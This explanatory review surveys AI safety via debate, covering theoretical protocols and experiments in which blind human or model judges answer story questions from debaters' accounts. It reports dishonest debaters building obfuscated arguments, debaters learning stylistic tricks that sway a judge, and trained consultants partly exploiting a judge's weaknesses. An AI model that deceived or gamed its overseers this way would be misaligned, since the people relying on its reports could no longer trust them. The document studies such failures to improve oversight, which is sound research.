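The ten-passage example favours the truth by design. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), a short preprint, models debates in which the truth may not have this advantage. The judge in this model is credulous and ignores the fact that the parties choose their evidence. The judge scores each answer by the logarithm of its relative probability and picks the answer with the higher score. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of the answer it supports if that answer is false, and 1 + λ if it is true. The truth is therefore easier to support than a falsehood when λ is positive, and harder when λ is negative.

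A judge who starts out 90% sure of the correct answer favors it by ln 9, or about 2.2 points of log odds. A lone adviser can overturn this lead with three pieces of evidence for the wrong answer. When two debaters argue for opposing answers, their evidence largely cancels out, and the judge moves toward the correct answer by only λ points per round. If λ is 0.1, debate could still correct a judge who starts out 90% sure of the wrong answer, but it would take 22 rounds. If λ is negative, each round moves the judge toward the wrong answer.

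Sornwanee's agents choose their own answers, one after the other. With two agents and two possible answers, if the debate would be long enough to overcome the judge's initial opinion, both agents name whichever answer is easier to support, because an agent that took the other side would lose. If λ is negative, both name the wrong answer, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to be right. The judge then sees two experts agree, and no debate takes place. Most experiments on blind judges prevent this by assigning the answers, but the debater with the less plausible answer still loses.

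Whether λ is positive depends on the question, and a judge cannot find out from the debate. The model also assumes that an agent can always find new evidence for either answer. Debaters who must quote from a fixed text eventually run out of new evidence, and this exposed the dishonest debater in the ten-passage example.

### Claims that no quote can prove

No quote can show that something is absent from a text. In the debate about Teena, the honest debater's case depended on Eddie not giving his lesson on isotopes during the hike. To prove this directly, the debater would have had to show the judge everything that happens on the hike. But if the lesson did take place there, the opponent could have refuted the claim by quoting a single line. The opponent quoted a conversation at dinner instead, and the judge could reasonably conclude that no better quote existed.

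The judge depends on the opponent to expose a false claim. Suppose a consultant claims that a letter in a story never arrives. If it does arrive, the consultant will not volunteer the line that shows this, and the judge does not know where to look. An opponent who has read the whole story has a reason to find that line. If the opponent does not dispute the claim, it gains support, provided that the opponent would have recognized the line and had room to quote it.

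Lipman and Seppi (1995) generalize this in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*. In their model, several informed parties send messages in sequence to an uninformed decision-maker and can prove only some of what they claim. They look for rules of inference that always lead to the correct conclusion, even if the decision-maker knows very little about the parties' preferences or strategies. The parties need to be able to prove surprisingly little if the decision-maker knows that they want conflicting decisions, because one of them will have a reason to correct any mistaken inference. As Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) put it in *Debates and Decisions*, the listener can believe a certain party unless someone refutes its claim.

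The parties in such models care only about the decision. In an earlier working paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, Lipman and Seppi give trials, lobbying and political debates as examples, and AI debaters trained to win also fit the description. So the judge needs to know much less than Heckett and Conitzer's politician does. But the opponent must still be able to refute any false claim that would change the verdict, because otherwise a judge who believes unrefuted claims will believe false ones too.

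The opponent also has to use the refutation, which the honest debater in the debate about Tangier failed to do. Unlike debaters in equilibrium, actual language models and students overlook winning moves, and a judge who treats a debater's silence as proof will then be misled.

Glazer and Rubinstein describe a procedure that greatly reduces how much evidence the judge must read. In the example with ten passages, one debater would list four and claim that they all favour its side. The opponent wins if it can quote a listed passage that does not, and loses otherwise. An honest debater can list four passages that do favour its side, but a dishonest debater has only three, so its list must include at least one that the opponent can quote against it. The judge reaches the correct verdict after reading at most one quote, whereas counting quotes took seven, four from one side and three from the other.

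The gain comes from letting one debater make a claim without proving it and the other choose which part to test. Irving and colleagues base their complexity results on repeating this step. The judge needs only to know that the incorrect answer has fewer than four passages and to be able to tell which side the quoted passage favours.

### When there is room for only two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein mainly ask how a listener should judge a very short debate in which speakers can only present evidence for their own side. Five aspects of a question each favour one of two outcomes, and the outcome favoured by most of them is correct. Both debaters know all five aspects and cannot lie. Three arguments from the same debater would prove that side correct, but the listener has time for only two arguments in total.

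The five aspects have 32 possible combinations of values. The table shows how many of these result in the listener reaching the wrong outcome. When the debaters speak at the same time, a verdict decided by a coin toss counts as half a mistake.

| Procedure | Mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks and wins with any two arguments | 10 |
| One debater speaks, best rule | 4 |
| Both speak at the same time, best rule | 5 |
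| One speaks and the other replies, best rule | 3 |

When only one debater speaks, the best rule is to divide the aspects into a group of three and a group of two, and accept two arguments only if they come from the same group. A debater with at least three aspects in its favour always has two in one group, but a debater with only two often has one in each group and so correctly loses.

When the debaters take turns, the best rule specifies which replies count. For instance, if the first debater presents aspect 1, the judge accepts only aspect 2 as a reply, even though the other aspects matter just as much. A debater who replies with aspect 3 has in effect admitted that aspect 2 favours the opponent. The judge therefore learns from the debater's choice of argument as well as from the argument itself.

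People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students in Tel Aviv to defend the claim that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, after an opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students could present evidence about only one of Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City, and the evidence was equally good for each. Half chose Manila, the city nearest Bangkok. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another group of 62 students chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein describe these results as support for an intuition that needs more experiments.

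The results in the table are less encouraging for debates in which both sides write at the same time, as in the study by Khan and colleagues. With only two arguments, such a debate does worse than listening to one side under a good rule. This may not hold for debates with several rounds, in which each side can answer the other's earlier arguments.

A judge who uses these rules has to know that there are five aspects, that they count equally, and which aspect each argument concerns. Glazer and Rubinstein also expect people to use only rules that they can state in everyday language. If the rule for the capitals may mention only whether a city is in the Far East, adding an opponent makes the outcome worse, because the best debate with a reply leads to seven mistakes, while hearing a single speaker still leads to only four.

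### When a debater may have nothing to show

So far, both parties have known all the evidence. In real disputes, a party that presents no evidence may have found none, or only evidence against itself. Glazer and Rubinstein summarize a 1994 model by Shin in which each party receives each piece of information only with some probability, and can withhold it but not falsify it. In one equilibrium, each party reports only the information that helps its own case.

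When neither party presents evidence, the judge should consider how likely each was to have found some. Suppose the two answers are equally likely to be true. Party 1 finds proof 80% of the time when its answer is true, while party 2 does so only 40% of the time when its answer is true. Neither party would then present anything 20% of the time if party 1 were right, and 60% of the time if party 2 were right, so the judge should favour party 2 by three to one. In legal terms, the burden of proof falls on the party that was better placed to find evidence.

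To reason this way, the judge has to know how likely each party is to have found the evidence it would need. The judge can reasonably know this when the debaters are two copies of the same model, because both have read the same story and are equally good at searching it. If neither finds a convincing quote, the judge should stay at even odds. If one debater is a much stronger model, its failure to find a quote should count more heavily against it. But a judge who doesn't know which debater is stronger can't make this adjustment, and may well be more impressed by the one that writes better.

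## How much of the evidence must the judge be able to check?

If debaters care only about winning, a judge who cannot check any of the evidence learns nothing from them. But checking a single fact can be enough if the debate leads the judge to the right one.

Suppose a shop has 1,048,576 sales records, and two debaters who have read them all disagree about how many sales ended in a refund. The honest debater says 300,000 and the dishonest debater says 300,001. In each round, they divide the disputed records into two halves and each state a count for both. They then move to a half on which they differ. The debate might go like this:

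| Records in dispute | Honest count | Dishonest count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 300,000 | 300,001 |
| 524,288 | 160,000 | 160,001 |
| 262,144 | 85,000 | 85,001 |
| … | … | … |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

After 20 halvings, one record is left. The dishonest debater says the customer got a refund, the honest debater says the customer did not, and the judge looks at the record.

The dishonest debater has to give a false count for at least one half, because the honest counts add up to 300,000 and the judge would see that this contradicts its total. The honest debater's counts are all true, so the dishonest debater is wrong wherever the two differ, down to the last record. A bigger lie takes the same 20 rounds to expose. The judge does 40 additions and reads one record. A small random sample, by contrast, would almost never reveal that a total is off by one.

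A judge who cannot open any record can follow the same 20 rounds and check the same sums. These narrow the dispute to one record, about which one debater says "refund" and the other says "no refund". The judge has no reason to believe either, so cannot settle the dispute.

Suppose the judge can open every record except 1,000 that are sealed. The dishonest debater can safely lie only about those, so the judge can still determine the total to within 1,000. That is enough to establish that more than a quarter of the sales ended in refunds, but not whether there were 300,000 refunds or 300,001. The judge must be able to check any record that could change the answer, even though the judge will check only one.

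### What a judge with limited time can decide

Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count the prime numbers below some very large number. One agent states the count for each half, the other points to a half where the count is false, and they repeat this until the judge only has to test whether a single number is prime. The judge can do that test by arithmetic, without access to any outside evidence, and needs the debate only because it lacks the time to do the whole count itself.

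"AI Safety via Debate" gives a general result for a judge who can do only polynomial-time calculations, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If an agent may offer a solution for the judge to check, like a completed sudoku, the judge can also confirm answers to questions in NP. Each further reply between the agents is thought to extend the range. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, and both agents play perfectly, debate decides every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

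The judge in this theorem can read the whole question, including any evidence that comes with it, so the theorem doesn't cover a judge who can't see the evidence.

### Counting the bits that the judge reads

Debate query complexity, the measure used in *Debate is efficient with your time*, is the smallest number of bits the judge must read for the honest debater always to be able to win. The abstract describes these as bits of the debate transcript. In the formal definition, however, the judge can read both the transcript and the input, and bits from either count. In the shop example, the input is one bit per record, for refund or no refund. (One sentence in the paper has the debaters ignorant of the input, but the proofs need them to know it.)

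Suppose a circuit of *s* simple logic gates would calculate the answer from the input. One debater writes down the output of every gate. The other names a gate whose stated output does not follow from its two inputs. Naming one gate out of *s* takes log₂ *s* bits. The judge reads the name, then the gate's output and its two inputs, which makes

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits in all. For a circuit of 8,388,608 gates, this is 26 bits, and a circuit twice as large would need only one more. At most two of the bits are evidence, when the gate takes its inputs directly from the records. The rest tell the judge where to look and what the first debater claimed.

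There is also a lower bound. If the answer depends on every bit of an input of length *n*, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, which is 20 for the shop. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, might look in fewer than 2<sup>ℓ</sup> different places. These places must include every bit of the input, because otherwise changing a bit could change the correct answer without changing the verdict. So 2<sup>ℓ</sup> must be greater than *n*, which gives the bound.

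A judge who can read only the transcript can decide only questions whose answer does not depend on the evidence. This is because, by the copying argument, two sets of records that differ in a single entry but have opposite correct answers can produce the same transcript. The paper uses this argument to show that choosing queries at random hardly helps, since a judge who errs at most a third of the time still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 queries.

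According to the main theorem, a judge who makes O(log *n*) queries, meaning at most some multiple of log *n*, can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the calculation may also use a hint of polynomial length that is the same for all inputs of a given length. The judge therefore needs to read very little to decide almost anything that debate can decide in principle. However, the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the query count doesn't measure how much they have to write.

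### Human judgment as an oracle

Records can show whether a refund was made, but the last step in a dispute is often a matter of opinion, such as whether a contract clause is clear. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents human judgment as an oracle, which answers any question in one step but whose workings nobody can inspect. The oracle can also stand for search results or sensor readings, so the model covers hidden evidence too. The debaters predict the oracle's answers, while the judge consults it directly, but as rarely as possible.

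In one version, a debater writes out its whole argument, the opponent points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge asks the oracle about that step alone. For a legal contract, a person would need to look at only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. The honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with no limit, whereas the original theory assumed that both sides had unlimited power.

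People do not always agree, so another version lets the oracle's answers vary. In one example, a debater reviews the research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. It has to state how likely a human rater would be to see that flaw, say 75%. If the opponent objects, raters look at the study, and the debater wins only if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the review. It grows with *K*², where *K* limits how far small shifts in the raters' opinions can move the final result. With *K* = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A practical version could presumably manage with far fewer, but the formula doesn't help estimate how many.

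These protocols need two debaters. A well-known theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true statement in PSPACE, but the theorem fails when the calculation includes calls to a black-box oracle. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that two models would in practice be equally able and one of them truthful, so they look for cases in which one prover is enough. One prover can be enough if the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's replies were wrong, but not if the answer depends on every reply, as the exact number of refunds does, because the verifier would have to check them all.

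One such question is whether more than a quarter of the sales ended in refunds. To deny this falsely, a prover would have to commit to a list that misstates at least 37,856 records. Checking 82 records at random would expose the lie 95% of the time, so a judge who can make such checks doesn't need a debate to answer the question.

### Errors that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires an argument detailed enough for a person to check any step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that such an argument may be far too long to write, even when the AI's calculation is short. The debaters would then have to split a claim into parts and examine only one, as they did with the sales records. That works if the honest debater knows which part is false.

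Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate (*Debate update*, 2020). They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution to it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two enormous primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so one of the ten claims must be false. But the test doesn't reveal the factor, and no known method finds it in a reasonable time. The honest debater has to guess a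 range, which the dishonest debater then divides into ten more. After six rounds, the chance that the chosen range contains the factor is one in a million.

In this example, the honest debater could show the judge the test. But the rules let the dishonest debater choose how to split the claim, and other questions may have no such test.

Obfuscation is a problem when the evidence is too large, or the reasoning too hard, for the debaters as well as the judge. The judge's lack of access to the evidence does not cause it. In the shop example, the honest debater has counted every half and always knows where the lie is, and debaters who have read a 5,000-word story can look up any passage.

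### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate addresses this problem. It first appeared in 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem's definition of stability, a condition explained below. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, states how likely the parts are to be true, separately and in combination, but doesn't have to find the false part. The prover then picks a part and splits it further.

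The prover also says whether each estimate is too high or too low. It gains in proportion to the size of the error if it is right about the direction, and loses in proportion if it is wrong. No one reveals the truth before the last round, so the rules compare the estimate for a claim with the value implied by the estimates for its parts. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimates for the parts. Rewards grow from round to round so that an honest prover that eventually exposes an error more than recovers its earlier losses.

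The estimator's probabilities can imply that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each of the prover's ten claims is then 90% likely to be true, even though the original claim is certainly false. If the prover has no more information than the estimator about where the factor is, it cannot pick a range for which 90% is predictably too low, so on average it gains nothing.

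This makes things harder for an honest prover. Suppose all ten parts of its claim are true. A dishonest estimator can give each a probability of 90% and still insist that the whole claim is false. Each estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points, so the prover earns little by exposing one. The protocol therefore needs stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong,

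$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A conclusion that needs all ten of its parts to be true has a ρ of 10. If a conclusion needs support from only a majority of studies, and two thirds support it, ρ is about 4 regardless of the number of studies.

In an argument with *d* levels, an honest prover can guarantee itself an average payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. With a suitable estimator, a prover that answers only a fraction *a* of questions correctly can average little more than *a*/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. Developers could therefore tell from the payoff whether training had worked.

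The prover must know the answer to every part and find at least one stable way to split its claim, or it will lose even when it is right. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds only on average over many questions, and only for an estimator that adapts to a prover with a fixed strategy. The proof constructs this estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so training would have to find it in some other way. The bound on the estimator's effort also contains the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for a claim split into *q* parts, which is 64 for two parts and over a billion for ten.

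### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater splits its claim into parts and commits to an answer for each. The opponent can then win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors in the parts, or pick a part at random for further debate.

Suppose the claim is that most of the 99 papers on a topic support some assumption, and the first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the debater must have misreported at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of finding a misreported paper, even without knowing anything about the papers. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn the claim, and a random pick might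 have only a 2% chance of finding it. The opponent can object that the argument from 50 papers is too sensitive to error, and the first debater then loses even if all 50 do support the assumption.

In general, the opponent picks a false part with probability at least 1/ρ at each level. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64, so 191 debates would expose it 95% of the time. Each debate ends in at most one human judgment, while checking everything would take nearly a million judgments with 99 parts at every level.

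Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol has a guarantee that holds for every individual question, and honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on the same argument as long as human judgment remains a black box. If ρ is at least 4 at each of three levels, and the parts at the bottom are all different, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 consultations of human judgment, counting those by an honest opponent as well as by the judge. An opponent who has already examined everything can lead the judge to the error in a single check, as in the shop example, but that examination counts toward the total.

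### What the proofs take for granted

In the shop example, the verdict depends on the judge's reading of a single record. If the judge misreads 1% of records at random, about 1% of verdicts will be wrong. Predictable mistakes do more damage. If the judge always mistakes an exchange for a refund, a dishonest debater can lie about just one exchange, and the 20 rounds will lead the judge to that record every time. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what debate can achieve when human judgment is wrong about some of the questions it has to settle.

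The honest debater must not make mistakes either. If it classifies 99.99% of the records correctly, it still gets about 105 wrong. An opponent who knows about one of these errors and can choose which half to examine may be able to steer the debate to it and win.

Debaters also have to know what the judge will accept. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that earlier proofs assume this knowledge, whereas models in training must learn it from the verdicts. In some of their examples, competing debaters cannot learn the correct answers, while cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also construct problems in which a learner with a perfect judge makes at most *d* mistakes, but *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*.

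The question must also split into parts that the judge can check. A question that asks for a count splits easily this way, but a question about a story may not. The debate about Tangier narrowed to who speaks certain lines, but the judge could confirm only the words of those lines, not the speaker.

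## How well have judges done when they could not read the text?

Researchers have had to measure how often a judge answers questions about a story correctly from two debaters' accounts, because no theorem predicts it. The main experiments use QuALITY, the data set by Pang and colleagues that includes the question about Teena. Each question has four possible answers. The debate experiments keep only the correct one and a wrong one that had tempted earlier readers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

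### Judges who could skim the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. A writer could use up to 500 characters and attach up to three excerpts. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, 50 cents if it was wrong and 10 cents if it was correct, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

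The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds for each question. They could look at the story during that time, so they were not blind, and clicking on an excerpt took them to its place in the story. On some questions they had only the story, on others they also had the excerpts, and on others they had the arguments as well.

| What the judge had for 90 seconds | Correct answers |
|---|---|
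| Story | 68.0% |
| Story and excerpts | 73.3% |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 71.7% |

These figures cover about half of the questions. In each of these, the wrong answer had misled hurried readers, and careful readers had found it the most plausible wrong answer. The figures for the remaining questions fell in the same order.

The excerpts raised accuracy by about five percentage points, and the arguments added nothing. Of the 91 workers surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading. Workers who reported reading the excerpts were more accurate than those who did not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference.

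The writers never saw each other's work, so nobody pointed out when an argument was misleading. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a counterargument to each side in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They picked the better half of a group of 32 judges and gave them five minutes for each judgment, with the story at hand. With only the story and excerpts, these judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. When they also had the arguments and counterarguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, which is not a statistically significant difference. The arguments still made no difference when Parrish and colleagues changed the payments so that judges could expect to earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure.

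### Human debaters and judges without the story

The judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues could not open the story. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns.

Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and with samples of this size, debate's true advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. Michael and colleagues also started the consultancies four months after the debates. By then, both the judges and the people trying to deceive them had more practice, and the group of participants had changed. Partial checks for such differences supported the result.

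Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%). Judges therefore did better while seeing less of the text. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant's claim has little credibility without a supporting quote. Lipman and Seppi describe this kind of inference in theory.

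The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. Under the logarithmic rule, they averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Stopping at even odds before the first round would have scored −1, which is better than the consultancy average. Part of the loss comes from the penalty for extra rounds and the rest from overconfidence, because a judge who is right 74% of the time and always reports 74% confidence would average −0.83 before the penalty.

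Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in place of the human debaters. Human judges were right in 78% of these debates and 80% of the consultancies, so adding an opponent did not improve accuracy. GPT-4 supplied about a third as much new quoted text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was text it had already used.

GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one. Perhaps it lied clumsily enough for judges to notice, and they still had some doubts when it was honest. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. An opponent is most useful when there is a skilled deceiver to expose, so it would help less against GPT-4.

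Michael and colleagues argue from these results that debate improves as the debaters become more skilled, while consultancy gets worse. When people replace GPT-4, judges' accuracy rises from 78% to 84% in debate and falls from 80% to 74% in consultancy. But neither change is statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill.

### Why did debate help in 2023 but not in 2022?

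Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the most relevant excerpts, while Michael and colleagues tested whether a second advocate helps a judge who would otherwise hear only one. The results would not conflict if the arguments didn't help but the second advocate did.

Michael and colleagues themselves give three reasons. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another reply. Their judges could ask questions. And their judges had no access to the story and so had to rely on the debaters, whereas a judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from anything the debaters write. (They say that the judges in both earlier studies had 90 seconds with the story, but in the two-turn study the limit was five minutes.)

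Questions from the judge are probably not the explanation. Khan and colleagues later found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could intervene between rounds or only read the finished transcript. This surprised them, since a judge who can intervene can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. But their debaters were language models, and human debaters may make better use of a judge's questions.

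Access to the story is a more convincing reason. Judges who could skim it answered more than two thirds of the questions correctly without any help, so the debaters had less to add. These judges could also look up an excerpt in its context, whereas a blind judge relies on the opposing debater to provide it. The debaters differed too. In 2022, freelance writers attacked arguments that other people had written months before, and nobody had to defend a claim afterwards. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time with human debaters, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

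### Language models as debaters

Human debates are slow to collect. Michael and colleagues took almost a year to get from their first pilots to their final results. Models can produce thousands of debates and also learn from them.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training runs at Anthropic with fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. Earlier attempts there had failed because the models did not engage with their opponents. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater write a single argument without seeing the other side's, and told it to answer likely objections. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, read both arguments but not the story.

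Training rewarded a debater according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer, and penalized the other debater by the same amount. At the same time, the judge learned from the answer key to predict the correct answer. Radhakrishnan then tested it on 500 new questions:

| Training steps | Judge with both arguments | Judge with question and answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
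| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Debate's advantage over the naive baseline grew from about 6 points to almost 11. A judge trained on the same questions without the arguments did not improve on new questions, so the gain came from reading the arguments better rather than guessing better. However, Claude 2 could answer two thirds of these questions without being told anything about the story, so the naive baseline was high and debate had less room to improve on it.

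Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, but the judge was much less accurate when one debater was stronger than the other and had the wrong answer. Before the judge was trained alongside them, the debaters also learned a stylistic trick that swayed it. They said that the correct answer looks right at first glance but that a closer look favours the wrong one.

Khan and colleagues found a larger effect without training any debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, which wrote 16 candidate arguments for every turn. Another copy, which had not seen the story, chose the one most likely to convince a judge. A debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per debater in each. A consultant had 300 words per round, so the judge read about the same amount either way.

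The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. The researchers did not use the answer key to select judges and gave them no feedback during the test.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and the difference was statistically significant both when they only read transcripts (p = 0.001) and when they took part (p = 0.048). The 953 human judgments covered only 47 questions, so a different selection of stories could change the figures noticeably. Debate also did better than consultancy when models judged 400 questions.

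With a consultant arguing for one answer, GPT-4-Turbo gained only six points over the naive baseline, while people gained 18. With debate, where the judge hears two opposing cases, each gained 28.

### What the quotes contribute

The copying argument implies that a judge should learn nothing from ideal debaters who have no verified quotes to show. Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo judges with only the arguments, only the quotes, or both.

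Judges were most accurate with quotes alone, least accurate with arguments alone, and in between with the usual combination of both. The order was the same in debate and consultancy. Without quotes, a debater with the wrong answer can make up another version of the story. Adding arguments to the quotes also helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. This agrees with Parrish and colleagues' 2022 finding that excerpts helped people and arguments did not.

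If the only aim is to get the most accurate verdicts from a model judge, these results suggest that debaters should pick passages without commenting on them. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they are more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models. In some cases, a judge would also struggle without them. Teena's judge, for example, needed someone to explain when Eddie talks about isotopes.

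Automatic verification can also make the evidence look better for the wrong side. In one debate that Radhakrishnan reproduces, the debaters argue over where Dan takes Blote. Dan has promised Blote a factory for time machines but steers the craft to a prison. The debater for the factory had verified quotes in which Dan reads out the factory's address and points to a building. The debater for the prison quoted the decisive lines, in which the craft passes through a barred door, but the program marked them as unverified. The program marks a quote with a small copying error the same way as an invented one.

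### More persuasive debaters and consultants

For debate to be useful with future models, judges should become more accurate as debaters get better at persuading them. To test this, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models. They varied how many candidate arguments each debater wrote before choosing one, and let some debaters revise their arguments after criticism. The debaters then competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo.

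The tournament results yield ratings on the Elo scale, which is best known from chess. A debater with rating *E*<sub>1</sub> beats one with rating *E*<sub>2</sub> with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing incorrect ones. If the first rating is 200 points higher than the second, the rating formula predicts that when the debater faces a copy of itself, the side with the correct answer will win 76% of the time.

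Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer, and the advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. The same held when they replaced the judge with Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model that chose the arguments had neither the story nor the answer key and did not select for truth, so developers could use the same method on questions that no one can mark.

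Quotes seem to explain part of the trend. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, while weaker ones made up more of theirs. If debaters learn that real quotes win, the side with more real evidence should benefit, as in the example with ten passages. The trend might stop once all debaters quote well. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) consider it ambiguous among the strongest models that Khan and colleagues tested.

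With consultants, Khan and colleagues found the opposite. The more persuasive the consultant, the less accurate the judge. Some of this follows from arithmetic. Let *h* be the share of honest consultants that the judge believes and *d* the share of dishonest ones. With equal numbers of each,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{h + (1 - d)}{2}$$

Arnesen and colleagues point out that the judge believed the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. If *h* and *d* average 90%, then *d* must be at least 80%, and accuracy is at most 60%. If the judge believed every consultant, accuracy would be exactly 50%. A debate judge cannot make this mistake, because believing one debater means rejecting the other.

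In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher who worked on both the 2023 experiment and the one by Arnesen and colleagues calls this judge, GPT-4-Turbo, "way too exploitable". Accuracy could therefore have fallen because GPT-4-Turbo agreed too readily, rather than because persuasive consultants always make judges worse. Testing this required repeating the experiment with a more sceptical judge.

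### Training debaters to win

Arnesen and colleagues made such a judge by fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on the human verdicts from the two earlier studies. Before fine-tuning, the model had agreed with consultants 72% of the time, though they were right only half the time. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, trained first to imitate existing debates and then by debating itself.

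At each of its turns in practice, the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge's confidence in the model's side at the end, averaged over all the ways the debate continued, gave each version a reward *r* between 0 and 1. The training method, a variant of direct preference optimization, turns two rewards into a target for how strongly the model should prefer one version to the other:

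$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If one version leads to an average confidence of 80% and the other to 60%, the target is about 80% in favour of the first. When the difference in reward is small, the target is close to 50%, so the model learns little from a speech that was only slightly better.

The training made the model much more persuasive. Against versions from other stages of training, its win rate rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10<sup>−6</sup>), although the debaters' training had not rewarded correct verdicts.

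Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy did not change. The harm that Khan and colleagues had observed disappeared with a judge that agreed less readily, but training still improved accuracy only when there was an opponent.

By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start, while consultants quoted 70% fewer. The consultants' decline was barely statistically significant because the amount they quoted varied so much. In their second speech, 98% of the text they quoted had already been quoted in their first.

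Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which had not been used in the training, judge the same speeches. It ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had, with a correlation of 0.98 between their win rates under the two judges. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned to exploit the original judge's weaknesses.

### How much does the reply matter?

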